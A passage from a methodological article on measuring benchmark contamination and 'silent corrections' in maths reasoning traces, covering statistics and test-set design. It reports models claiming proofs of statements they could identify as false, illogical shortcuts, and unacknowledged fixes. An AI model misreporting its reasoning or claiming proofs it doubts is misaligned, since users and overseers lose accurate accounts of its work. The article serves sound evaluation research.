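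A problem's subject may also affect the kind of error a model makes. On problem 5, o3-mini listed eight sets of four digits as adding up to 18, but three added up to 17. In that rollout, the mistake led to a wrong answer. A long list of cases gives a model many chances to make such mistakes, and it could correct some of them without saying so.

### Leaked papers and changing contestants

MathArena's method assumes that contestants at the same quantile are equally able from year to year. Cheating puts this assumption in doubt. Exam papers have leaked for both AIME and the American Mathematics Competitions (AMC), which students take to qualify for AIME, usually the previous November.

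The 2024 contestants qualified through a round affected by a leak. The Saratoga Falcon, a school newspaper, reported that the Mathematical Association of America (MAA) had identified the test site behind a leak and disqualified it. Stuyvesant High School in New York cancelled two AMC exams, according to The Stuyvesant Spectator's *stuyvesant cancels administration of the amc 10a and amc 12a*. Slashdot's *The Cheating Scandal Rocking the World of Elite High-School Math* (2024) quotes a Wall Street Journal report in which an MAA spokeswoman confirmed that entire exams at every level had been online hours or days early. The MAA said in *Competition Updates* that it had set the qualifying scores after a thorough review and would continue to disqualify cheaters.

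A leaked AIME paper raises human AIME scores, while a leaked AMC paper can lower them by letting weaker students qualify and, when cut-off scores rise, keeping some stronger ones out. If the 2024 AIME leak had the larger effect, human scores that year were too high and MathArena's comparison understates contamination, whereas a larger effect from the AMC leak would mean the comparison overstates it.

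These changes would have to shift human scores by 10 to 20 points, or about two or three questions out of 15, at the levels where the models scored to create the whole gap. That seems unlikely on the available evidence, so contamination is still the better explanation for most of the AIME gap. The smaller HMMT gap doesn't settle whether contamination is the cause. HMMT has its own papers and contestants, so its gap could be smaller because models hadn't memorised the problems or because its human scores were more reliable.

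Human scores from 2026 will be harder to use. *In a Top Math Contest, the Cheaters Are Winning* (Javeri, 2026) reports that copies of the autumn 2025 AMC 12 were openly for sale before the exam. According to *losing meaning*, an investigation by the Seattle school magazine Tatler, more than 250 students then got perfect scores on one version, up from a previous record of 46. The qualifying score rose by nearly 20 points, the largest increase in the contest's history. Tatler also verified that someone had posted the second 2026 AIME paper online at 5:46 a.m. Pacific time, before the exam window opened at 11.

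Data on human performance is also becoming scarcer. El Estoque's *allegations of cheating cast doubt on the integrity of elite academic olympiads* (2026) notes that the MAA didn't publish the 2026 qualifying scores for the national olympiads. Researchers will need other evidence of how hard that year's exams were for people.

### Other measures of difficulty

AIME problems generally get harder towards the end, so researchers can match them by position, comparing problems 1–5, 6–10 and 11–15 across years. The organisers fix the order before any model attempts the exam, so models' recall can't affect it. In Lemmata's review, the leading models struggled mainly with the last three problems. But the order reflects difficulty only roughly. Lemmata found that a straightforward approach worked well on problem 11 but led to a long, messy calculation on problem 9. Matching by position also can't show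 whether the whole exam was harder in a given year.

**Expert ratings.** Experts can rate each problem for the number of steps, the need for an unusual idea and the amount of calculation. They should not know the problem's date or the model's results, but they may still recognise famous old problems and underestimate their difficulty. Ready-made labels are a weak substitute. Mahdavi and colleagues sorted problems from the Art of Problem Solving forum by educational level, but warned that level was not the same as difficulty. Qwen2.5-Math-72B solved 45.9% of the college problems and only 42.7% of the high-school ones.

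**Success rates of an unexposed model.** A model that saw neither set can provide a measure of difficulty that reflects what models find hard. *Excess Separability* (2026) proposes using a panel of models that are older than the test or have verified clean training data. A problem's difficulty is the share of the panel that solves it, and researchers then resample the problems until both groups have the same spread of difficulty. An alternative is item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the difficulty of each problem and the ability of each model together. In its simplest form:

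probability of a correct answer = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(difficulty − ability))

A model has an even chance on a problem whose difficulty equals its ability.

The main obstacle is finding a reference model that is both old enough and capable enough. A model released before AIME 2024 would satisfy the release-date rule for both the 2024 and 2025 contests. But MathArena found that models released before September 2024 solved less than 10% of HMMT 2025. Such a model would fail nearly every problem, so its results couldn't distinguish hard problems from very hard ones.

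Researchers have better options for later comparisons. The original DeepSeek-R1 came out just before AIME 2025 and solved 70% of it. It could be the reference in a study with AIME 2025 as the old set and AIME 2027 as the new one. Researchers could also use its traces for the difference-in-differences calculation described earlier.

Reference scores need enough rollouts to be reliable. Suppose the old set is mostly easy and the new one mostly hard, and researchers pair problems that the reference model solved in two of four attempts. The old problems in these pairs are probably easier than their scores suggest, because the model was unlucky on some of them, and the new ones are probably harder. This is regression to the mean. *Excess Separability* warns that it can create an apparent contamination effect when researchers use the same items to fit and evaluate a measure, and recommends evaluating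 on different items. After matching problems, researchers can run new reference rollouts to check whether the pairs are equally hard.

*Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (2026) predicts how difficult tasks will be before any agent attempts them, then compares the predictions with actual results. Tasks that turn out much easier than predicted may be familiar or contaminated, and those that turn out much harder may have faulty tests. This could help researchers choose which tasks to inspect, but a task may also be unexpectedly easy simply because the prediction was wrong.

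Trace length is a poor basis for matching problems by difficulty. Long traces usually indicate harder problems, and length is easy to measure, but recall can change it. A model that recalls the answer to a hard old problem might write only a few lines. Matching by length would pair that trace with one from an easy new problem, and part of the resulting gap would come from difficulty. If recall instead leads to longer traces with more errors, adjusting for length could remove part of the effect being studied.

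The tested model's own success rate is a poor measure of difficulty because recall makes hard old problems look easy. The length of the official solution, or of the reasoning traces of a model that hasn't seen the problems, would be a safer measure.

Most studies can sensibly match problems by subject and by an unexposed model's success rate. If no suitable model exists, they can use position in the exam instead of success rate. Researchers should choose the measure and the difficulty groups before they label any traces. Otherwise they could try several and keep the one that gives the result they expected.

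### A decline with several explanations

LiveAoPSBench, Mahdavi and colleagues' test set of forum problems, shows how hard a trend is to interpret without a good measure of difficulty. Scores fell by 2.4% to 23.6% over 18 months, depending on the model, a decline that they tentatively blamed on contamination. All 18 models in their detailed results scored 0.8 to 3.0 percentage points lower on problems from January to August 2024 than on those from 2023.

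There is some direct evidence for contamination. Mahdavi and colleagues found that 13.2% of problems from the first four months of 2023 shared a run of ten words or symbols with Numina, a popular collection of maths training data, compared with only 6.9% of problems from May to August 2024. If a model solved every overlapping problem and 35% of the others, the drop in overlap alone would lower its score by about 4 points. This is enough to explain the decline, although a matching phrase doesn't prove that a model trained on the problem or remembered its answer.

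The monthly results suggest that difficulty also varied a lot. All 18 models did better on problems from March 2024 than on those from January, then worse again on those from August. Qwen2.5-Math-72B scored 40.5%, 45.1% and 33.2% in those months. A changing mix of problems would explain this rise and fall more naturally than memory of old problems. The accuracy of the answer key may have varied too, because the answers come from forum replies and recent posts have had less time to attract corrections. Human checkers marked 5% of a sample of the 2024 answers as incorrect.

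Comparison with an unexposed model, here one trained entirely before 2023, would help separate these explanations, as long as that model solved enough of the problems for a drop of one or two points to be visible.

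## Working with few new problems and rare behaviours

New problems are scarce (one year's AIME has 30), and matching them with old ones for difficulty leaves fewer of both. Silent corrections are also rare. Arcuschin and colleagues ran five non-reasoning models once on each of the 12,500 MATH problems. Their autorater flagged silent corrections in 0.44% of DeepSeek V3's correct answers and 2.07% of Llama 3.3 70B's, with the other three models in between. On GSM8K's school problems, no model exceeded 0.12%. All these problems were old, so if recall produced some of the cases, the rate on new problems should be even lower.

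If a model solves 20 of the 30 AIME problems and makes silent corrections in 2% of its correct traces, sampling one rollout per problem has a 67% chance of yielding no correct traces with silent corrections.

### How many traces a study needs

If each correct trace is independent of the others, the chance of seeing at least one silent correction is:

chance of at least one = 1 − (1 − rate)^(number of correct traces)

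If a behaviour occurs in 2% of correct traces, a sample of 149 correct traces has a 95% chance of containing at least one example. A researcher who labels 149 correct traces and finds no examples can therefore say that the rate is probably below 2%, but not that it is zero.

Comparing two rates takes far more data. Researchers usually aim for 80% power, which means a four-in-five chance of detecting a difference that really exists, using a test that gives a false alarm 5% of the time when there is no difference. The number of traces required in each group is roughly:

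traces per group = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two true rates, and 7.85 comes from the choice of 80% power and a two-sided 5% test. If the rates are 2% on old problems and 1% on new ones, each group needs about 2,300 correct traces. The table shows how quickly the requirement grows as the behaviour becomes rarer:

| Rate | Traces for a 95% chance of seeing one case | Traces per group to distinguish it from half that rate |
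|---|---|---|
| 20% | 14 | About 200 |
| 2% | 149 | About 2,300 |
| 0.2% | 1,497 | About 23,500 |

A model that solved every short-answer problem in MathArena's yearly calendar once would produce 143 correct traces a year. Collecting 2,300 would take about 16 years.

These figures also assume perfect labels. Suppose an autorater catches 90% of real silent corrections and wrongly flags 2% of the other correct traces. True rates of 2% and 1% would then be measured as 3.8% and 2.9%, and telling those apart would take about 6,500 traces per group. If people checked every flagged trace and removed the false alarms, about 2,600 per group would be enough, and they would have to read only about 170 traces in total. Arcuschin and colleagues did such a check on the 2024 Putnam for illogical shortcuts, plainly invalid steps that lead to a correct answer and that the model never acknowledges. They confirmed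 14 of the 17 cases their autorater flagged.

### Why repeated rollouts add less than they seem to

Running each problem many times produces more traces, but rollouts on the same problem tend to resemble each other. The same awkward calculation comes up every time, and a model that remembers the answer in one rollout will probably remember it in others. A study with 100 correct rollouts for each of 30 problems would therefore have 3,000 traces, but these may not be enough to distinguish a rate of 2% from 1%.

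The within-problem correlation, *r*, measures this resemblance. It is 0 if two rollouts on the same problem are no more alike than rollouts on different problems, and 1 if all rollouts on a problem behave identically. If 2% of all rollouts contain a silent correction and *r* is 0.3, then when one rollout contains a silent correction, another rollout on the same problem has about a 31% chance of containing one.

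Survey statisticians use this correlation to calculate a design effect, the factor by which clustering reduces the value of a sample:

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*

Here *m* is the number of correct rollouts per problem. With *m* = 100 and a correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 99 × 0.3 = 30.7. The 3,000 traces are then equivalent to 3,000 ÷ 30.7, or about 98, independent traces.

The next table gives the effective number of traces from 30 problems:

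| Correct rollouts per problem | Total traces | *r* = 0.1 | *r* = 0.3 | *r* = 0.57 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| 10 | 300 | 158 | 81 | 49 |
| 100 | 3,000 | 275 | 98 | 52 |
| 1,000 | 30,000 | 297 | 100 | 53 |

The effective number of rollouts can't exceed the number of problems divided by *r*, the correlation between rollouts on the same problem, however many rollouts researchers collect. With a correlation of 0.3, going from 10 rollouts per problem to 100 requires labelling ten times as many traces but adds the equivalent of only 17 independent ones. At 10 rollouts per problem, distinguishing a behaviour rate of 2% from one of 1% would take about 850 problems in each group.

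The correlation of 0.3 is an assumption, but some evidence suggests that flawed reasoning clusters strongly. When Arcuschin and colleagues generated new rollouts for problems on which they had confirmed an illogical shortcut, shortcuts appeared in 65% of them, compared with a baseline of 18.8%. If that baseline is the average across problems, the implied correlation is (0.65 − 0.188) ÷ (1 − 0.188), or 0.57, the value in the last column. Silent corrections may cluster less, because an arithmetic slip is probably more random than a missing step in a proof. A pilot study can give a rough estimate of the correlation.

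Unequal numbers of correct rollouts per problem reduce the effective number of traces further. Suppose 15 easy problems give 100 correct traces each and 15 hard ones give 20 each. With *m* set to the average of 60 and a correlation of 0.3, the 1,800 traces are worth 96 independent ones. This estimate is too high because most of the traces come from half the problems. A better choice for *m* is the sum of the squared counts divided by the sum of the counts, which is 87 here and lowers the effective number to 67.

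The design effect describes how precisely a study can estimate a rate. Extra rollouts are more useful for finding a first example, because each one is another chance for the model to make a silent correction on a problem that tends to elicit one. Running each problem 100 times is therefore reasonable if researchers only want to know whether silent corrections ever occur on new problems, but if they want to compare rates, they should spend their money on more problems.

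### Calculating intervals from whole problems

Standard formulas for a confidence interval treat every trace as independent, which makes the interval too narrow. A simple alternative is to resample whole problems, a method called the cluster bootstrap:

1. Draw 30 problems at random from the original 30, allowing repeats.
2. Each time a problem comes up, include all its correct traces.
3. Calculate the silent-correction rate.
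4. Repeat this thousands of times, and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

If 30 problems have produced 100 correct traces each, and 60 of the 3,000 traces contain a silent correction, the rate is 2% and the usual formula gives an interval of 1.5% to 2.5%. But if all 60 come from two problems, with 30 each, a bootstrap sample of the problems may miss both or include them several times, so the interval widens to 0% to 5%. The model does make silent corrections on those two problems, but there is only a rough estimate of how often it would do so on another exam.

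To compare old and new problems, researchers can resample each group separately and calculate the difference each time. When two models have attempted the same exam, each draw of a problem should include both models' traces. This can narrow the interval for the difference between the models, because a problem that is difficult for both affects both rates.

The bootstrap fails if there are no silent corrections, because every resample gives a rate of zero. In that case, researchers can count problems instead of traces. For example, if none of 30 problems produced a silent correction, the 95% interval for the share of similar problems that would produce one in the same number of rollouts is 0% to about 12%.

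### A control with 19 unfinished traces

*Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early-Detection of Reasoning Non-Convergence* (Oladri, Mohamed and Jawahar, 2026) shows how easily a small control can mislead. It examines a different behaviour, reasoning that never terminates, in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small model that DeepSeek trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1. On many AIME problems, the model kept reasoning until it reached the limit of 10,000 tokens. Some of these unfinished traces still contained the right answer. As with a silent correction, this leaves open whether the model worked the answer out or remembered it.

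The model came out in January 2025, just before that year's AIME, so the exam satisfies the release-date rule. Oladri and colleagues compared it with a random sample of 200 older AIME problems, using one rollout for each problem:

| | AIME 1983–2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Finished traces | 124 | 11 |
| Correct | 112 (90.3%) | 11 (100%) |
| Unfinished traces | 76 | 19 |
| Correct | 5 (6.6%) | 0 |

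They suggest that the five correct answers in unfinished traces came from partial memorisation, and that this effect disappeared on the new exam. But 19 traces are too few to show that it disappeared. If the true rate on the new problems were still 6.6%, 19 traces would contain 1.25 correct answers on average, with a 27% chance of containing none.

Fisher's exact test is a standard way to compare small counts like these. Given five correct answers among all 95 unfinished traces, all five would land in the old group 32% of the time if the age of the problems made no difference. Adding the other splits that are no more likely than this one gives a two-sided p-value of about 0.58, so the result is unremarkable. Zero out of 19 is also compatible with a true rate of nearly 15%, more than twice the rate on the old problems.

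The old rate isn't very stable either. In an earlier run on the same 200 problems, 10 of 87 unfinished traces (11.5%) were correct. Both runs used greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most likely next token, so they should have been nearly identical. Comparing the earlier run with the new exam gives a p-value of about 0.20.

Difficulty could also explain the zero. Oladri and colleagues report that, among the old problems, unfinished traces were correct 18.2% of the time on problems 1–5 and 11.1% on problems 6–10, but none of the 41 on problems 11–15 was correct. The model could have seen all of these problems in training. If the unfinished traces in 2025 mostly came from harder problems, a zero would be unsurprising whether or not the model used recall. An unfinished trace can also contain the right answer without recall, because a model can work it out and then get stuck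 checking it.

A study would need about 120 unfinished traces in each group to distinguish a rate of 6.6% from zero. At 19 traces per exam, collecting that many would take more than six years of AIME exams.

The same control does support the study's main finding, that finished traces are more likely to be correct. On problems the model can't have memorised, all 11 finished traces were correct and all 19 unfinished ones were wrong. If finishing had nothing to do with correctness, the chance of this split would be about 1 in 55 million. A contrast this large is clear even with only thirty problems. But the 11 finished traces give only a rough estimate of how accurate finished traces are, since a true accuracy of 76% would still produce all 11 correct about one time in 20.

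The clearest change between the exams was how often the model finished, which fell from 62.0% to 36.7% (p ≈ 0.01). Oladri and colleagues suggest that the 2025 problems were harder or less familiar. Recall could also have helped the model finish some of the old problems, and this comparison can't separate the two explanations.

### A null result from nine pairs

A statistically non-significant result can be just as easy to misread. In *PhD Knowledge Not Required*, Wu, Lucchetti and colleagues (2025) built a test set, ReasoningWeekly, from 594 puzzles broadcast on American public radio. They suspected that models had trained on the show's transcripts, so they compared accuracy on puzzles from before and after December 2024. They concluded from a Wilcoxon signed-rank test (statistic = 9.0, p = 0.129) that the difference was not significant.

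The Wilcoxon test ranks the differences within pairs by size, then adds up the ranks of the positive and negative differences separately. A statistic of 9.0 with a p-value of 0.129 is exactly what the test gives for nine pairs with rank sums of 9 and 36. The unit of analysis was therefore a model rather than a puzzle or a trace, and each model had one accuracy figure for the old puzzles and one for the new.

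The models leaned in one direction, but not consistently enough to reach the 5% level, which with only nine pairs requires the smaller rank sum to be 5 or less. The test also treats the nine models as independent, even though they all answered the same puzzles. If the newer puzzles happened to be harder, most models would do worse on them, and testing more models would lower the p-value without adding any new puzzles. The show sets one challenge a week, so only a few months' worth could have appeared between the cutoff and the study.

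The result therefore doesn't rule out a moderate effect of contamination on these scores. The comparison also covers only final answers, so it can't detect silent corrections. A study of the models' reasoning on the same puzzles would have to label the traces and resample the puzzles.

### Models that make too few mistakes

The supply of new contest problems matters less if a model solves almost all of them without error. Dekoninck and colleagues report that GPT-5.5 scored 97% on both the 2026 AIME and the February 2026 HMMT. It also scored 98% on the 2026 USAMO proofs, whereas the best model available before the 2025 USAMO had scored just under 5%. Because of this saturation and concerns about contamination, MathArena has retired all its contest benchmarks and replaced them with questions from new research papers.

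A reasoning model that scores 97% may still make many errors in its traces and openly correct them, and only labelling can show how many it corrects silently. But if the problems are easy for the model, it will probably make fewer errors of any kind. If its silent-correction rate were 0.2% instead of 2%, a comparison would need about ten times as many traces.

A single exam can also have an unhelpful mix of problems. The research organisation Epoch AI made this point about capabilities in *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025), after experimental models from Google and OpenAI solved the same five of the six problems at the 2025 IMO. The article used difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the US team, who rated the five solved problems between 5 and 25 and the unsolved one at 50, a level that only two other IMO problems had reached since 2000. Such an exam could be even less informative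 for a study of silent corrections, because the models might solve the easier problems without errors and never solve the hardest, leaving no traces that contain errors but reach the correct answer. The most useful problems are those that a model usually solves but often makes errors on along the way.

### Finding more errors

The easiest solution is to use weaker and older models. They make more mistakes, and more exams have appeared since their release. The original DeepSeek-R1 is older than two AIMEs and two February HMMTs, which together provide 123 usable short-answer problems. But a model can be too weak to produce many correct traces. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B solved only 11 problems on AIME 2025.

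An older model is a good substitute for some questions but not others. DeepSeek-R1 is a suitable subject for testing whether recall can produce silent corrections at all. But results from early 2025 are weak evidence of how far to trust the traces of a model released this autumn, because newer models may do more reasoning without writing it down.

Harder problems allow researchers to study current models, but more of them contain mistakes, because selecting problems that models fail also selects problems with wrong answer keys or ambiguous wording. MathArena built a set called Apex from 2025 contest problems that four leading models failed on every attempt. Closer checking at a late stage cut the set from 24 problems to 12, because half had flaws that made them impossible to solve as written.

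A wrong answer key is especially harmful in a study of silent corrections. Researchers who use it will discard every trace that reaches the true answer, and will mark a trace as correct when an error happens to lead to the key's false answer. A labeller would then see a flawed derivation with a "correct" answer, which is the pattern the study is looking for. Researchers should have someone solve each hard problem independently before they label any traces.

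Apex is also a poor choice for studying the four models that MathArena used to select its problems, because those models produced no correct traces on them. The companion set, Apex Shortlist, is more promising. It has 48 problems that at least one of the models failed at least once, and the best model now solves 94% of them. Questions from research papers are harder still, but few people can label the reasoning in answers to them.

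Studying a more common behaviour would also allow researchers to learn more from small samples. When Arcuschin and colleagues relabelled traces on older Putnam problems with a stronger autorater, it flagged illogical shortcuts in 9.9% of DeepSeek-R1's correct answers and 43.1% of Qwen 2.5-72B's. At such rates, a few hundred independent traces can reveal a large difference. But illogical shortcuts and silent corrections may have different causes, so a result for one may not hold for the other.

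### Pooling exams and planning when to stop

Combining several contests is the best way to get more independent problems. Dekoninck and colleagues warn that single proof contests are too small to compare models reliably. But the old and new groups need the same mix of contests, as the comparison of proof scores in the previous section showed. Researchers can calculate the gap within each contest and then average the gaps. Adding models doesn't solve the shortage, because traces by different models on the same problem are also likely to be correlated.

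Published traces can save money if they are comparable. Epoch AI notes that MathArena chose each of its four answers per model on the 2025 IMO through a knockout among 32 attempts, with the model itself as judge. That selection could easily remove flawed solutions, so the winners can't be used to estimate how often a single rollout contains a silent correction. MathArena also found that the phrase "think step by step" made Gemini 3 Flash end its reasoning too early, and removed the phrase from all its prompts. Traces from before and after such a change shouldn't go into the same comparison.

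New exams arrive one at a time, and testing the data after each one and stopping as soon as the result is significant produces too many false alarms. With five equally spaced tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm rises to about 14%. A planned sequential analysis avoids this by fixing the number of tests in advance and using a stricter threshold for each. Under Stuart Pocock's rule, five tests would each use a threshold of about 1.6%. The study needs about 23% more data than a study with a single test if it runs to the end, but it can stop early if the difference is large. The batches of data added between tests should contain equal numbers of problems, not just of traces.

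A realistic study by a small research group might combine these methods. Suppose DeepSeek-R1 produced ten correct traces on each of 90 problems from its four post-release contests, and researchers matched these problems with 90 old ones. At a correlation of 0.3, each group would be equivalent to about 243 independent traces. That is enough to distinguish a silent-correction rate of 6% from one of 1% in a single final test, but far too few to distinguish 2% from 1%. If the study found no clear difference, the researchers should report the interval for the gap to show how large an effect of recall remains possible.

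## Keeping a test set fresh: rolling and private sets

A contest held in February 2026 satisfies the release-date rule for a model released that January, but not for one released in June. Repeating a study on newer models therefore requires newer problems.

Two common remedies are rolling and private test sets. A rolling set gains new problems on a schedule and drops old ones. Outsiders can check everything in it, but the problems are different each time. A private set keeps the same problems for years, but the public can't see them, so readers have to trust whoever holds them.

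### How MathArena renews its research questions

MathArena builds new editions of two sets of research-level problems each month. ArXivMath contains questions with short answers, such as a number or formula, and BrokenArXiv contains requests to prove false statements. Both draw on papers recently posted to arXiv, a website where mathematicians share new work. MathArena retires each edition after three months.

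In the original method, which Dekoninck and colleagues describe in detail, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview read the papers' abstracts and drafted about 200 candidate questions a month for ArXivMath. The same model then filtered them:

- It dropped questions that made no sense without the paper.
- It added any conditions that the abstract had left out.
- It dropped questions whose answers someone could infer from earlier work cited in the paper.
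- It dropped papers that mentioned using AI in the research.
- It searched the web to check that the authors had published in the field before.

A team member reviewed the remaining questions, then reviewed them again after models had answered them, because answers sometimes reveal an ambiguity. About 30 questions a month were kept.

The filter for earlier work matters most for a study of recall. It is a kind of near-duplicate search, but it covers only what the paper cites and relies on a language model's judgement. Researchers who find a silent correction on one of these questions should still search for older versions themselves.

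Since August 2026, MathArena has used a four-stage pipeline that works from the papers' source instead of starting with the abstracts, and it produces harder questions. An edition costs about $100 to build and takes a day of human review. Testing the models costs extra; running GPT-5.4 on the 56 statements in BrokenArXiv's March edition, for example, cost about $30. These costs add up for an academic project that tests many models every month, and MathArena skipped the July 2026 edition for lack of funds. A study that depends on someone else's rolling set should allow for such gaps.

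Models can use local tools, such as code execution, but have no internet access. Researchers studying written reasoning may prefer to turn off the code tools too, because a model that does its arithmetic in code writes fewer steps in which it could make and repair an error.

A retired edition remains a valid control for any model released before the edition's papers appeared, and it can serve as the "old" set for models released later. Researchers then have old and new problems from the same source in the same format. But a later model may never have learned the answer from a little-read paper, so researchers should check that it recognises the old questions before treating them as memorised.

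### Comparing one edition with another

Dekoninck and colleagues report that a model's scores on editions from before and after its release are almost always consistent. This suggests that models rarely gain much from the chance to see the papers. However, they give no figures for the comparison, and large effects can go undetected when editions are small. With 50 questions in each of two editions and a score near 50%, a comparison has 80% power only for a difference of about 28 points or more.

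Scores can vary a lot between editions. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, for example, scored 64% on the September edition of ArXivMath and 46% on the October one. Most or all of the papers behind both editions were already public when Moonshot released the model on October 23, so the drop doesn't reflect a difference between problems published before and after its release. If each edition had about 50 questions, the margin of error on the difference would be about 19 points, so chance alone could explain the 18-point drop. The October questions may also have been harder.

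Consistent scores are even weaker evidence about silent corrections. Suppose a model makes silent corrections in 2% of its correct traces on old questions, and recall causes all of them. Without recall, its score would fall by less than two points, a drop too small to detect with any monthly edition.

The August change makes some comparisons across editions unreliable. For a model released in July 2026, every edition from before its release used the old pipeline, and every later one used the new pipeline. If the model scores lower or makes more reasoning errors on the later editions, harder questions could be the whole explanation. In August, MathArena also replaced its rule-based answer checker with one based on a language model. That probably matters less, because the old checker and an earlier language-model judge had disagreed on fewer than 1% of answers.

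An experiment by Dekoninck and colleagues shows how much the method of writing questions can matter. They used three models to write 65 ArXivMath questions each from papers posted in September, then tested four models on all three sets, with two attempts per question and no tools:

| Model tested | Questions by GPT-6.1 Sol | Questions by Claude Opus 5.5 | Questions by Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|
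| GPT-6.1 Sol | 93.1% | 90.0% | 89.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 83.8% | 82.3% | 70.8% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 76.2% | 72.3% | 51.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 58.5% | 60.8% | 47.7% |

The models ranked in the same order each time, which is reassuring for a leaderboard. But Gemini's score differed by nearly 25 points depending on which model wrote the questions, even though the papers came from the same month. Nobody reviewed these questions by hand, so some may have been faulty. GPT-6.1 Sol still answered 89% of the questions Gemini wrote correctly, which suggests that bad answer keys explain only part of the difference.

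A project that changes its pipeline can keep comparisons with earlier editions valid by building one edition from the same papers with both the old and new pipelines. If a model that predates those papers makes silent corrections at different rates on the two versions, the pipeline change caused the difference. Without this overlap, researchers should compare only editions built with the same pipeline.

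### Counting claimed proofs of false statements

ArXivMath measures whether a model gets the right answer. BrokenArXiv comes closer to measuring the reasoning process, because it records whether a model claims to have proved a false statement.

To build it, MathArena takes a result from a new paper and alters it so that the two contradict each other. Suppose a paper proves that a certain kind of network can have at most 12 nodes. The altered statement might say that one with 13 nodes exists. The prompt asks the model to try to prove this, without hinting that it may be false. A language model then grades the response:

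| Response | Points |
|---|---|
| Claims to prove the statement as given | 0 |
| Quietly changes the statement, then proves the changed version | 1 |
| Says the statement is false, or admits it has no proof | 2 |

A model that changes the statement loses its one point if the new version still directly contradicts the paper. The middle category resembles silent correction because the model fixes something without acknowledging it. But it fixes the question rather than an error in its own reasoning, so the two behaviours need to be counted separately.

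On the editions from February to April 2026, GPT-5.5 earned 72% of the points, GPT-5.4 earned 38%, and most other models earned less than 20%. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview could often tell that a statement was false but would still claim to prove it when asked to. On the March edition, it earned only 13.8% when asked for proofs, but when asked whether each statement was true or false, it correctly rejected 60.7% of the false ones. It wrongly rejected only 18.7% of the true ones, so it wasn't simply calling everything false.

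Up to two rounds of criticism and revision raised Gemini's score to 34.8%, but GLM 5.1, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, improved only from 12.1% to 12.5%. Dekoninck and colleagues found that the models mostly tried to patch their proofs instead of giving up on the statement.

The grading seems fairly reliable. Three other models regraded the September responses and agreed exactly with the original grader 97–98% of the time. One tested model's score rose by as much as 7.5 points because some of its answers were ambiguous or incomplete, but no other score changed by more than 2.3 points.

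BrokenArXiv can't measure silent corrections directly, because those require a correct final answer. It also grades only the response, so it would miss a contradiction that the model identified in its reasoning trace but left out of the proof. As on ArXivMath, recall could raise scores, because a model that recalls the paper should be more likely to reject the false statement. Researchers could check for this by comparing how often a model claims a proof on editions from before and after its release.

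The set may be most useful for testing an autorater. If the original paper is right, every claimed proof of a false statement must contain an error. Researchers could give these proofs to the autorater they plan to use and count how many it accepts. Because the papers are new, the autorater couldn't rely on having memorised them.

### LiveBench and LiveCodeBench

LiveBench covers maths, reasoning, language, coding, data analysis and instruction following. Inspect Evals' *LiveBench*, the documentation for a shared collection of testing software, describes a plan to replace all the questions every six months and to delay publishing the newest ones. The software lets researchers choose a release by its date. According to Epoch AI's *LiveBench*, each release fixes the questions and the grading rules, so scores within one release are comparable. A paper that reports a LiveBench score without naming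 the release therefore leaves out information that readers need to compare it with other scores.

LiveCodeBench dates every programming problem by its contest, so researchers can easily select problems newer than a given model. The website systems-analysis.ru reports that release_v6 was still the latest public version of LiveCodeBench's code-writing set on July 10, 2026. The newest problems in that version date from April 2025. It remains a good control for models released before then, but it has no new problems for models released in 2026. Researchers should check when a "live" set last received problems before using it as a control.

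The LiveCodeBench task in which a model predicts the output of a short program would suit a study of silent corrections particularly well. Researchers can run the program and record the value of every variable after every line, which gives them an exact reference for each step in the trace. If the model writes that a counter is 7 when it is 8, and later uses 8 without comment, a script could find the correction without an autorater to judge the arithmetic. New programs also take little effort to write, so the old release date matters less for this task.

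Tan and colleagues maintain a rolling set of newly published text and measure how well models predict it. The July 2026 edition has 7,000 samples, including news, fiction, scientific papers and code. The set is easier to renew than a set of problems because it needs no answer key, but it produces no traces because the models never write out any reasoning.

### Private sets and who can see them

FrontierMath is a private set of very hard maths problems, many at research level, run by Epoch AI. Withholding the problems keeps them out of web pages and forum posts, so ordinary data collection is unlikely to pick them up. But in January 2025, Epoch AI acknowledged that OpenAI had funded the work and had access to a large share of the problems and solutions, apart from a set held back for testing. *MathArena* criticises this kind of selective access as unfair to other developers. It also complicates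 studies of recall, because a problem may count as unseen for one company's models but not for another's.

Testing a hosted model also exposes the problems to the company that runs it, which receives the full text of each question and generates the trace on its own computers. The company may have promised not to train on such data, but outsiders can't verify this. The first run is safe because the version being tested can't have learned from a question the company has only just received, but the company's later models could in principle have trained on it.

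Grading can expose even more. MathArena's prompt for checking answers contains the problem, the correct answer and the model's reply. If researchers used a similar prompt with a private set and a hosted grader, they would send the answers to the grader's developer. If they also labelled individual steps, they might have to send the complete reference solution, because the autorater may need it. A team that wants to keep a set private should run both the tested model and the autorater on its own machines, which requires open weights. If it must use hosted models, it should record which company received which problems and treat those problems as possibly exposed in that company's next release.

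Keeping a test set private also makes studies of reasoning harder to check. To verify a claimed silent correction, a reader needs both the problem and the steps. Publishing the trace reveals most of the problem, even without the question, because a trace usually restates the question and works through its details. If researchers publish only the labels, readers have to trust the labeller. Scores on a private set also require trust, but this matters more for reasoning studies because labelling a step often requires judgement.

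Public sets allow much closer checking. Stanford AIMS's *MathArena Platform* collects published attempts on 1,414 items from ArXivMath, BrokenArXiv and two other MathArena sets, along with the original requests and full conversations. Anyone who doubts a result can reread the responses or label them differently.

Test makers can also publish the problems but not the answers. Project Euler, a website of maths problems meant to be solved with a computer, adds a new one most weeks and doesn't allow others to publish the solutions. MathArena checks models' answers by submitting them through the website. This keeps official answer keys out of circulation, but users can still post their own solutions elsewhere.

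Delaying publication is often a better compromise:

| | Rolling public set | Private set | Set published after a delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| New for later models? | Only the latest editions | Yes, until someone exposes it | Yes, until publication or exposure |
| Can outsiders check traces? | Yes | No | Yes, after the delay |
| Can different models get the same unseen problems? | Only if all were released before them | Yes | Yes, during the delay |
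| Main cost | Constant supply of problems | Expert problems and security | Both, but for a shorter time |

### What benchmark saturation says about privacy

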